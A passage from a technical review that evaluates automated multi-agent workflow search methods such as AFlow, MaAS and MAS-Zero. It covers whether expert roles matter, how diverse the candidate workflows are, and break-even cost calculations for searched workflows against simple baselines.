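The program assigns experts by line number, not by subject. If the first part of a question concerns cell biology, the physics expert still gets it. Each expert sees only its own line, not the original question or the other parts. Dividing the question may still help by making the model plan, but the expert roles cannot help in the way their names suggest. A simple control to test whether the roles matter would give every call the same one.

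Jwalapuram and colleagues ran this kind of control on DyLAN. With GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond, four general assistants scored 54.4% and task-specific experts scored 53.4%. The difference is less than two questions, so the roles had no detectable effect. All the agents agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5, which left little for discussion to change.

Few of MAS-Zero's final answers came from its search. The verifier chose among nine candidates, four from fixed methods and five from the search. It picked a searched candidate less than 15% of the time, compared with the 56% expected from random choice. Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards candidates that come early in the prompt. But the fixed methods always came first, so the verifier may have chosen them for their answers rather than their position. Shuffling the candidates would distinguish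 the two explanations. Either way, MAS-Zero's lead over voting on HLE-Maths with GPT-5 probably came mostly from choosing among simple methods.

Two other systems choose from a set of methods for each question, and neither appears to have learned to match the choice to the task. MAS-Orchestra never chose self-consistency on any of the five benchmarks, although it was available. It chose debate for 84.9% of GPQA-Diamond questions and 79.2% of the much harder HLE-Maths problems. Jwalapuram and colleagues describe the mixture of operators MaAS used on GPQA-Diamond as close to its untrained starting point. They attribute this to the strength of GPT-5, since only cost distinguishes the sampled workflows when all of them answer correctly. On BrowseComp-Plus, where long documents make every extra call expensive, 74.2% of the operators MaAS activated were plain direct calls.

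### How different the candidates are

A collection of workflows could be useful even if none of them is outstanding, provided that they solve different questions. El and colleagues tested whether they do by comparing which validation questions each workflow answered correctly. They measured the overlap between two workflows with cosine similarity, which is the number of questions both get right divided by the geometric mean of the numbers each gets right. They found the workflows too similar to complement each other well, particularly when the prompt showed the best seven.

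This measure rises with accuracy. Two workflows that are each right on 60% of questions, with independent errors, have a similarity of about 0.6. At 30% accuracy, the similarity is about 0.3. The workflows in the full archive may therefore be less similar partly because they are less accurate. El and colleagues acknowledge this bias and report similar trends with a second measure, which counts disagreements.

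They also pooled the 90 workflows from three searches and counted the questions that at least one workflow answered correctly. With the initial library, this coverage was 94.4% on GPQA, while the best single workflows averaged 35.2%. Ten independent random guesses among four options would also include the right answer 94.4% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 0.944), so the gap doesn't show that a system could gain much by picking the right workflow for each question. Because the 90 workflows covered no more questions than ten guesses would, they must make many of the same mistakes.

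Answers on MGSM are numbers, so guessing cannot explain the 95.3% coverage. But repeated samples from one prompt also cover many more questions than a single sample does. The coverage of 90 workflows still needs to be compared with that of 90 answers from one good prompt.

### A task with a known procedure

Analysing satellite images often requires a fixed order of steps, such as fetching data, correcting it and then detecting changes. In *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether AFlow could find a workflow for planning such analyses. The search used 248 tasks, and the test used the other 996. Every method used GPT-4o-mini and listed the tools it would call, but did not run them.

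| Method | Essential tools included | Proposed tools that were needed | F1 | Similarity to the reference plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| AFlow | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Debate | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Hand-designed hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

AFlow's plans contained fewer unnecessary tools than chain-of-thought plans and were closer to the reference in structure, but they left out just as many essential tools. AFlow's combined F1 score was only 0.02 higher. An untuned debate was much better at including the essential tools.

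The benchmark favored the hand-designed hierarchy, because Li and colleagues built the hierarchy around dependencies between tools and generated the tasks from a graph of such dependencies. As with the finance task, a useful structure existed that AFlow did not find, and the comparison had no chain-of-thought baseline with the procedure in a single prompt.

### When the search cost comes back

El and colleagues write the total cost of answering n questions as $C_0 + nC_i$, where $C_0$ is the search cost and $C_i$ is method i's cost per question. They then ask when a workflow found by search becomes cheaper per correct answer than a hand-built method.

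Let the workflow have accuracy $a_w$ and cost $C_w$ per question, and let the baseline have accuracy $a_b$ and cost $C_b$. The two costs per correct answer are equal when

$$\frac{C_0 + nC_w}{n\,a_w} = \frac{C_b}{a_b}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n^* = \frac{C_0}{\dfrac{a_w}{a_b}C_b - C_w}.$$

A break-even point exists only if the denominator is positive, so $C_w/C_b$ must be smaller than $a_w/a_b$. A workflow that costs twice as much to run must be more than twice as accurate to break even, which is impossible if the baseline is right more than half the time.

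In AFlow's HumanEval results with GPT-4o-mini, the workflow solved 94.7% of the problems at $0.00039 per problem, and self-consistency solved 91.6% at $0.00137. Adjusted for the difference in accuracy, the workflow saves 0.947/0.916 × $0.00137 − $0.00039 = $0.00102 per problem, so it takes about 980 problems to recover each dollar spent on the search.

Zhang and colleagues don't report what their searches cost. The MaAS paper puts one AFlow search at $22.50, and the table uses that figure for each comparison.

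| Searched workflow run with | Alternative | Problems to break even |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Self-consistency, GPT-4o-mini | 22,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | One chain of thought, GPT-4o-mini | never |
| GPT-4o | Self-consistency, GPT-4o | 720 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | Direct call, GPT-4o | 4,800 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | Direct call, DeepSeek-V2.5 | never |

A search on HumanEval should cost less than $22.50 because the validation set is small. Running at most 33 problems five times in each of 20 rounds produces at most 3,300 answers. These would cost about $1.30 at the winning workflow's price, plus the cost of the calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lower search costs would reduce the numbers in the table proportionally but would not change the "never" entries. The comparisons with self-consistency also depend on cost figures that look like estimates.

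El and colleagues found that on DROP and MMLU, workflows from the initial-library version of the prompt became cheaper per correct answer than the best hand-built method after about 15,000 questions. Workflows did not become cheaper at any number of questions on the other two benchmarks, MGSM and GPQA, or with the other two versions of the prompt.

The MGSM result shows that the criterion is demanding. Judging by the test scores, the initial-library search multiplied accuracy on MGSM by 1.35, the largest gain on the four benchmarks, but its workflows must have cost more than 1.35 times as much to run as the hand-built method. On DROP and MMLU, accuracy rose by factors of only 1.12 and 1.08, but running costs must have grown by smaller factors.

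Another disadvantage of full-archive searches is that the prompt grows each round. If the archive starts with seven designs and gains one per round, the optimizer model reads a total of 645 designs over 30 rounds, compared with 210 if it sees seven each time. The workflows from full-archive searches were also the most expensive to run on average.

Published search costs can overstate $C_0$. Hu and colleagues report costs of $500 for ARC and $300 for each other benchmark, but these include evaluation. On ARC, three quarters of the attempts were on test puzzles, which a user would not need. If the cost was proportional to the number of attempts, the ARC search itself cost about $125.

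### What a right answer is worth

Cost per correct answer is a sensible measure when a wrong answer does no harm, for instance because an automatic check rejects it. El and colleagues note that their analysis suits such cases best. In other cases, a user might pay much more than a fraction of a cent to avoid an error. If each additional right answer is worth v dollars, the search pays after

$$n = \frac{C_0}{v(a_w - a_b) - (C_w - C_b)}$$

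questions, provided that the denominator is positive. By this measure, the HumanEval workflow can beat a single chain of thought, which the earlier criterion ruled out. Its accuracy is 6.1 points higher and it costs $0.00018 more per problem. With a search cost of $22.50, it pays after 52,000 problems if a right answer is worth one cent, 3,800 if it is worth ten cents, and 370 if it is worth a dollar.

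Whether the search pays for itself depends as much on the baseline as on the value of a right answer. Suppose a hand-written loop that samples programs and runs the same tests scored 93.7% at the same running cost as the workflow. The search would then add one percentage point instead of 6.1, and at a dollar per right answer it would take 2,250 problems to recover its cost. If the loop matched the workflow's score, the search would never pay for itself. It also wouldn't when the winning workflow is a three-way vote, which anyone can write without a search.

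Neither formula includes the work of designing the alternative. This hardly matters for chain-of-thought or voting, because code for them already exists, but a person has to spend time designing a specialised workflow. Zhang and colleagues paid annotators $10 an hour, and at that rate $22.50 buys a little over two hours of work. A search that replaces several days of an engineer's work could save money on the first batch of questions, even if its workflow is no better than the one the engineer would have written.
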